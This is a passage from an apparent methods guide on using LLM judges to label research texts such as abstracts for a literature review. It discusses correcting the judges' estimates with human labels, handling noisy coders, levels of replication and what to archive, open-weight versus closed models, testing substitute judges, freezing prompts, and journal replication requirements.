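In the reversed-trend example, if the team has unlimited verdicts and reviewers label 200 older and 200 newer abstracts, applying the tuned correction in each group gives the right estimate on average, a rise of 5 points. But the standard error is 2.7 points, so the rise would be statistically significant less than half the time. With the human labels alone, it would be significant about a third of the time. The uncorrected verdicts would almost always give a significant result in the wrong direction. Many of the "missed" differences are therefore cases where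 the team has too few human labels to know the answer, and the correction makes this visible.

When Baumann and colleagues counted both kinds of error, 1,000 human labels alone did best, leading to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, compared with 31% to 50% for model labels alone. With very few human labels, however, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk. Choosing the model that performed best on the human-labelled texts also reduced the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

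### Tests that favour the corrections

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They ran logistic regressions on four datasets, using labels from four models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and repeated each test 250 times. They measured how close the coefficients were to those from a regression using expert labels for every text.

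On average, prediction-powered inference gave closer estimates than the same number of expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning gave closer estimates still. But on a dataset about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than both alternatives, and the researchers could not explain why. Agreement between the models and the experts did not predict the problem. Both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the researchers excluded smaller samples.

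The two studies partly measure different things. Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result fell on the wrong side of the significance threshold, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the right coefficient. This can't be the whole explanation, because a more precise unbiased estimate should also miss fewer real differences. Dataset size may matter too. Baumann and colleagues allowed the human labels to cover up to 70% of a dataset, which leaves few other texts on which the judge can add information. In the other study, design-based supervised learning also lost its advantage when experts had labelled nearly every text.

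Using human labels to correct a judge's results is most likely to help a team that has several hundred human labels, a much larger set of items without them, and a judge whose labels correlate well with people's. An estimate from the human labels alone needs no extra labelling, so the team can report both estimates. It should decide in advance which is the main result.

Researchers can also get more precise results from the same human labels by making better use of the judge's output. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probability of each label, not just the most probable label, can noticeably change the precision of a corrected regression. An abstract with a 55% probability of "include" then counts differently from one with 99%. Such differences are harder to capture with a judge that reasons before answering, because its final probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1.

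### When the human labels disagree

If the human labels contain errors, a correction based on them moves the judge's results towards those errors. Having several people label each item and taking the majority label can reduce the errors, but not when the labelers all make the same mistakes on difficult items.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items, of which two coders labelled about 10%. The true regression coefficient was 1, but the uncorrected model labels, one coder's labels and the standard correction with a majority label all gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The coders' errors hardly affected the estimated share of positive items, because mistakes in opposite directions nearly cancelled. A team that checked only this share could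 have thought the labels were good enough for the regression.

Chew and Williams add a second round of correction. An expert gives a final label to some of the items that the coders labelled, again with known probabilities. These final labels correct the coders' labels, and the result corrects the judge's. For the review team, the procedure could look like this:

1. Two reviewers independently label a random sample of abstracts.
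2. An expert decides every abstract on which they disagree, and a random tenth of those on which they agree.
3. In the analysis, each agreed abstract that the expert checked counts ten times, to represent the nine that the expert didn't read.

Checking some of the abstracts that reviewers agree on is essential, because two reviewers can agree by making the same mistake. In the simulations, this method removed nearly all the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Discarding the coders' labels and using only the expert's was similarly valid, but the errors were up to 21% larger. When the coders and the judge were both poor, the coders' labels added almost nothing.

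The researchers also tested the method on about 116,000 comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks, all from Wikipedia discussion pages. A separate panel of crowd workers provided the reference labels. The two-stage correction came close to the reference result, while the standard correction with majority labels missed it in every trial.

Any bias in the expert's labels remains in the result. When a text has more than one defensible label, the expert's choice also settles how the labels are defined, and another expert might define them differently. For such texts, the team could report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest, and correct both ends.

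## What must be kept for others to replicate the study?

Other researchers can still check a study after the provider retires the judge model if the original team kept the texts, the judge's raw replies and the human labels. They can no longer run the same judge, but doing so is only one of four levels of replication.

### Four levels of replication

| Level | What the second team does | What a matching result shows | Possible after a closed model's retirement |
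|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Reruns the analysis on the archived labels | The published numbers follow from the labels | Yes |
| Same judge | Labels the texts again with the same model | The judge gives similar labels at another time or for another team | No |
| Substitute judge | Labels the texts with a different model | The finding does not depend on one model | Yes |
| New coders | Has other people code the texts | The finding does not depend on the original coders | Yes |

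Papers use different words for these levels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" when the data and the model stay the same, "robustness" when only the model changes, and "reproducibility" when only the data changes. Some disciplines swap these terms, so stating what stayed constant is clearer.

A reanalysis should match the original results exactly, because it doesn't use a language model. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, archives every raw API response, and its analysis scripts read only those files. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) also checks 1,280 stored files against their hashes, short codes that change if anything in a file changes, and reports no mismatch. An exact match doesn't show that the labels are right. Every reanalysis of the running example would find the same 120 inclusions, even though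 50 of them are irrelevant.

A second run of the same judge will rarely produce exactly the same labels as the first. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Randomness In Large Language Models* that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a proprietary API, and that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera similarly propose that a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results.

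Suppose the screening judge always gives the same verdict on 980 abstracts and includes each of the other 20 half the time. If it includes 120 abstracts on average, about 96% of runs will include between 116 and 124. A second team that gets 122 has replicated the result. If it gets 135, the judge must have changed, since including all 20 borderline abstracts would bring the total to only 130.

This standard works only if the original team ran its judge several times, because one run doesn't show the spread. An erratic judge also meets it more easily, since almost any result falls within a wide spread. The original team should therefore report whether its conclusion holds across all its runs.

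New coders depend on the written instructions, which may leave out much of what the first coders knew. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024, updated April 2026) had people classify what customers wanted in service dialogues. Three research assistants who had developed the instructions together agreed at an average kappa of 0.61, while three others who received only the finished instructions agreed at 0.23. The first group had probably settled many difficult cases in discussion without writing down every decision. A team that wants others to repeat its coding should also archive notes of those discussions.

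### What to archive

| Level | What the second team needs |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Raw replies, labels, the parser and its rule for unreadable replies, analysis code, software versions |
| Same judge | Texts, full prompts as sent, snapshot name, date, host, every setting including defaults, failed calls; for an open-weight model, also the parameters, serving software and hardware |
| Substitute judge | Texts, prompts, coding instructions, human labels that the team did not use to develop the prompt |
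| New coders | Texts, coding instructions, notes of discussions, sampling method, each coder's own labels |

For the abstract-screening example, the record of one verdict could look like this. The model name and other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Abstract 412, with its DOI and a hash of the title and abstract |
| Prompt | Full system and user text as sent; template version 3 |
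| Model requested | `judge-model-2026-05-12`, a fixed snapshot |
| Model named in the reply | `judge-model-2026-05-12` |
| Host | The developer's own API |
| Time of reply | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Settings sent | Temperature 0; at most 500 tokens |
| Settings left at default | Top-p 1; no seed; built-in reasoning off |
| Failed calls | One timeout at 10:41:36, then the same text sent again |
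| Raw reply | "The abstract does not state how patients were assigned to groups. EXCLUDE" |
| Parser | Version 1.2; takes the last INCLUDE or EXCLUDE; sends replies with neither to a person |
| Stored label | Exclude |
| Human labels | Reviewer A: include. Reviewer B: exclude. Agreed label: include |

This is one of the 30 relevant papers that the judge missed. The judge's raw reply shows why it excluded the paper, and the separate human labels show that one reviewer also excluded it. If the team had kept only the agreed label, the exclusion would look like a plain mistake by the judge, and nobody could calculate agreement between the human reviewers.

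Failed calls matter because they may not be random. If long abstracts time out more often and the code skips them, the study loses long abstracts without anyone deciding to drop them. Unreadable replies can distort the data in the same way. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) ran automatic format checks on each reply. It flagged replies that still failed after automatic correction but kept them in the analysis, so a reader can repeat the analysis without them.

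Lars Vilhuber, who checks authors' data and code for the American Economic Association, suggests in *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* logging every call with a small piece of code that records its time, inputs and output. Such a log may be the only practical evidence when a rerun is too expensive or the data are confidential. Vilhuber acknowledges that authors could alter a log and recommends tools that add hashes. Hashes can reveal later changes to the log but can't prove that the replies came from the named model.

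### Open weights and closed models

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue for open-weight models in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, mainly because replication shouldn't depend on a private company. They also wanted to measure energy use, which is impossible when the model runs on someone else's servers.

Storing the parameters isn't enough, because labels can vary between commercial hosts, as the routing-service experiment showed, and local runs depend on the complete hardware and software setup, as Coqueret and colleagues warn. The *reproducible output* guide for localLLM, a package that runs models from the statistics program R, shows identical answers to a repeated question when the seed is fixed, even at temperature 0.9. The package can therefore reproduce its answers on one setup, but another team would have to recreate that setup.

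Local software also has defaults that are easy to miss. McLaren and colleagues ran six open-weight models through the program Ollama, which uses a temperature of 0.8 if a model's documentation doesn't specify one. Three of the six ran at that setting. Ollama's model names also didn't show that versions of DeepSeek R1 have different base models. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters use Meta's Llama, while the other small versions use Alibaba's Qwen. McLaren and colleagues noticed this only when they looked into odd results.

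Someone also has to store the parameters for years. Many developers publish them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but Vilhuber describes its commitment to long-term preservation as weak. Academic archives such as Zenodo and Dataverse formally commit to it, but researchers still lack good tools for preserving more than about 200 gigabytes. A model with more than 100 billion parameters exceeds that size when stored at 16 bits per parameter.

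The main argument for closed models is the quality of their labels, and Vilhuber accepts that researchers may have to trade quality against reproducibility. Suppose a closed judge would find 90 of the 100 relevant papers, while the best open-weight judge the team can run would find 70. Choosing the open-weight judge would let others repeat the screening, but the team would miss 20 more relevant papers. For a single literature review, the closed judge is the better choice, because its archived replies still allow the other three levels of replication.

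If a study measures the same thing every year, such as incivility in politicians' posts, its results are comparable only if the judge stays the same. A closed model may not be available for long enough, so an open-weight judge could be the better choice even if its labels are slightly worse, as long as its errors don't change with the material.

### Testing a substitute before the model retires

A team that uses a closed judge can also find an open-weight substitute while both models are available. Cheng and colleagues built their workflow, SILICON, around this idea. They define "robust reproducibility" as the ability to reproduce labels after the original model is no longer available.

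The workflow starts with the instructions and the human labels, so that a difference between two models isn't just the result of a vague definition. Coders label a sample, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions until they agree well on fresh texts. Across six tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with the expert labels (kappa) was 0.1 to 0.5 higher under the revised instructions than under instructions adapted from earlier research. This comparison favours the revised instructions because the experts used them to produce the labels.

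Every candidate model then labels the same texts, and a logistic regression compares how often each one matches the experts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{match}_{im})}{1-P(\text{match}_{im})} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_m$$

Here $\text{match}_{im}$ is 1 if model $m$ gives text $i$ the experts' label and 0 otherwise. The closed model is the baseline, so $\alpha_m$ shows how much better or worse the open-weight model does. The calculation accounts for all the models labeling the same texts. If the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha_m$ includes zero, Cheng and colleagues accept the open-weight model as a substitute.

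One study tested four closed and three open-weight models on nine tasks from management research. A closed model had the highest kappa on six tasks, and the paper reports that on each of these, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference from it. The paper calls this a "baseline reproducibility guarantee", which is too strong. On the service dialogues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.43 and the best open-weight model only 0.25. The paper's regression uses the share of correct labels instead of kappa, so the two measures can disagree, but a gap this large should worry anyone who plans to switch to an open-weight model.

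A substitute judge can also pass the test only because the sample is small. Suppose that people label 200 abstracts, and the closed judge alone is right on 34 of them while the open-weight judge alone is right on 20. The closed judge is then 7 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 14 points. Because the interval includes 0, the open-weight judge passes, although it could be 14 points less accurate.

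It would be safer to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 5 points, and accept the substitute only if the whole interval stays within that limit. This takes more labels. If the judges were equally accurate but differed on 27% of abstracts, as here, about 415 abstracts would be needed to keep the interval within 5 points on either side.

A substitute can be as accurate as the closed model but mislabel different texts, so the team should also run its main analysis with both sets of labels while the closed model is still available.

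### Prompts that suit one model

A substitute may do badly because the team wrote the prompt for another model. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, advises researchers to regard a prompt as tailored to the model they developed it on. Cheng and colleagues' results for sorting business proposals into six categories show how much this can matter. These are the kappas with the expert labels when the instructions were in the system prompt:

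| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Model told to take on a relevant role | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Model told to reason step by step | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Claude seems clearly better with the step-by-step prompt, while Llama does with the role prompt. Some of the variation may be noise, but a team that tuned its prompt on Claude would probably still underrate Llama as a substitute.

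Researchers can let each model write its own prompt. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven models each wrote three prompts from the same published guidelines for research on brain organoids, small lab-grown tissues that mimic the brain. Each model then merged its three prompts into one and used it to assess ten articles. This is fairer to each model, but differences in the results may then come from the prompts as well as the models. A team replicating a study could report results with both the original prompt and an adapted one.

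### Freezing the prompt before the final check

Teams normally revise a prompt by comparing the judge's labels with human ones, which makes the final agreement look better than it is. Suppose a review team tests 20 prompts on a sample with 40 relevant abstracts, and each prompt would find 70% of relevant abstracts in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will find about 33 of the 40 on average, or 83%, by luck alone. Real prompts share many errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller. A second team that used the winning prompt on new abstracts would find about 70% and might wrongly suspect that the model had changed.

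McLaren and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the definitions, answer options, examples and alternative prompt styles before they tested any model. One of their four political science tasks was to judge whether speeches in the European Parliament present climate change as near or distant. On that task, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.57 with the standard prompt, 0.64 when told to reason step by step, and 0.23 when told to act as an expert. When prompts make this much difference, researchers who try many of them can easily pick one that makes their results look better.

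For teams that want to revise their prompts, McLaren and colleagues recommend dividing the human-labelled texts into three parts:

1. Take any examples for the prompt from the training part.
2. Compare models and prompts on the validation part.
3. Freeze the whole pipeline, run it once on the test part and report that result.

A team with few human labels can instead give the judge the same instructions as the human coders and leave those instructions unchanged. Fang and colleagues add that researchers should decide in advance how much agreement their study needs, so that they also know when to stop revising. The archive should include every prompt the team tried, the date it froze the final one, and a list of the texts in each part. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that researchers don't normally report the prompts they discarded.

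### What journals and data editors ask for

Many economics journals have a data editor who checks the replication package (the data, code and documentation that authors supply with a paper). Coqueret, Vilhuber and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and packages that use language models, with guidance for authors and data editors. To show why the standard is needed, they use sentiment labels for companies' official filings and trace how random variation in the labels affects regression results.

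The conclusion that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a proprietary API seems to conflict with what some journals check. According to the Econometric Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, when its team has access to the data, it certifies that the code "precisely reproduces the published results". A study with an LLM judge can meet this requirement if the check starts from the judge's archived replies. The main script should therefore read those replies by default and call the model only when the user asks for new labels.

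Other requirements range from general to specific. The Journal of Marketing asks authors of conditionally accepted papers for the data, programs and any other details that others need to replicate the analyses. With an LLM judge, those details must include the prompts. The journal policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence* asks for full scripts and prompts when the result is important, along with the model's version and dependencies. McLaren and colleagues' own list has seven items:

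- the model's name, version and number of parameters
- quantisation
- the full prompt or a representative template
- temperature and other sampling settings
- whether the prompt contained examples, and how the researchers chose them
- hardware
- running time and energy use

This list suits models run on a team's own machines. It leaves out the date, the failed calls and the parser, all of which matter when the model is accessed through a commercial service.

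The AEA Data Editor's *AEA Replication Package Preparation*, a checklist in a pilot project, covers ordinary computing problems. It calls for one main file that runs everything, file paths that work on any computer, and a list of the software packages. It has no item on language models, so a team could complete it without archiving any raw replies. The pilot also offers a website that runs authors' code in a standard environment and certifies the output. The site generally supports Stata, R and MATLAB, while most AI-based research in the social sciences uses Python, according to Vilhuber.

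Researchers often leave out even basic replication materials. Vilhuber reports that only about 31% of replication packages in top economics journals contain a main script. That figure covers economics in general, but studies with LLM judges may do no better, given the omissions that Imran and Zaman described in software engineering.

### Confidential texts, licences and cost

Some teams cannot publish the texts that the judge read. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to explain why, and generally rejects a promise to supply data "upon request" if the authors decide who receives them. A controlled-access archive is better for interview transcripts. The judge's raw replies may need the same protection, because a judge that explains its label often quotes the interviewee.

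Confidentiality also limits the choice of judge. In 2024, Törnberg relayed advice not to send confidential data to OpenAI's models, and recommended that researchers run a model on their own hardware where possible. Doing so protects participants during labelling, but it doesn't make the transcripts safe to publish.

Licences cause a similar problem for social media posts and for abstracts from commercial databases. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written situation reports, released identifiers and hashes for 76,484 records from a licensed dataset instead of the texts. Anyone who obtains the dataset can find the same records and confirm that the text is unchanged. This fails if the dataset disappears or the owner edits it. For each of 264 model outputs, the paper also lists the time, the model, and hashes of the request and output. A hash can confirm a copy of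 an output, but nobody can recover the output from it, so a team should archive the text wherever the licence allows.

Labelling the 1,000 abstracts again would cost little, but Vilhuber warns that repeated runs over large datasets can cost thousands of dollars. Teams that can't afford to repeat such a run can still analyse its stored output. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tested how well models describe their own behaviour, allows for this by designating its stored measurements as the reference for its published numbers, and its protocol and code as the reference for studies of new models. Storage is cheap, since 1,000 replies of 200 words each take up less than two megabytes.
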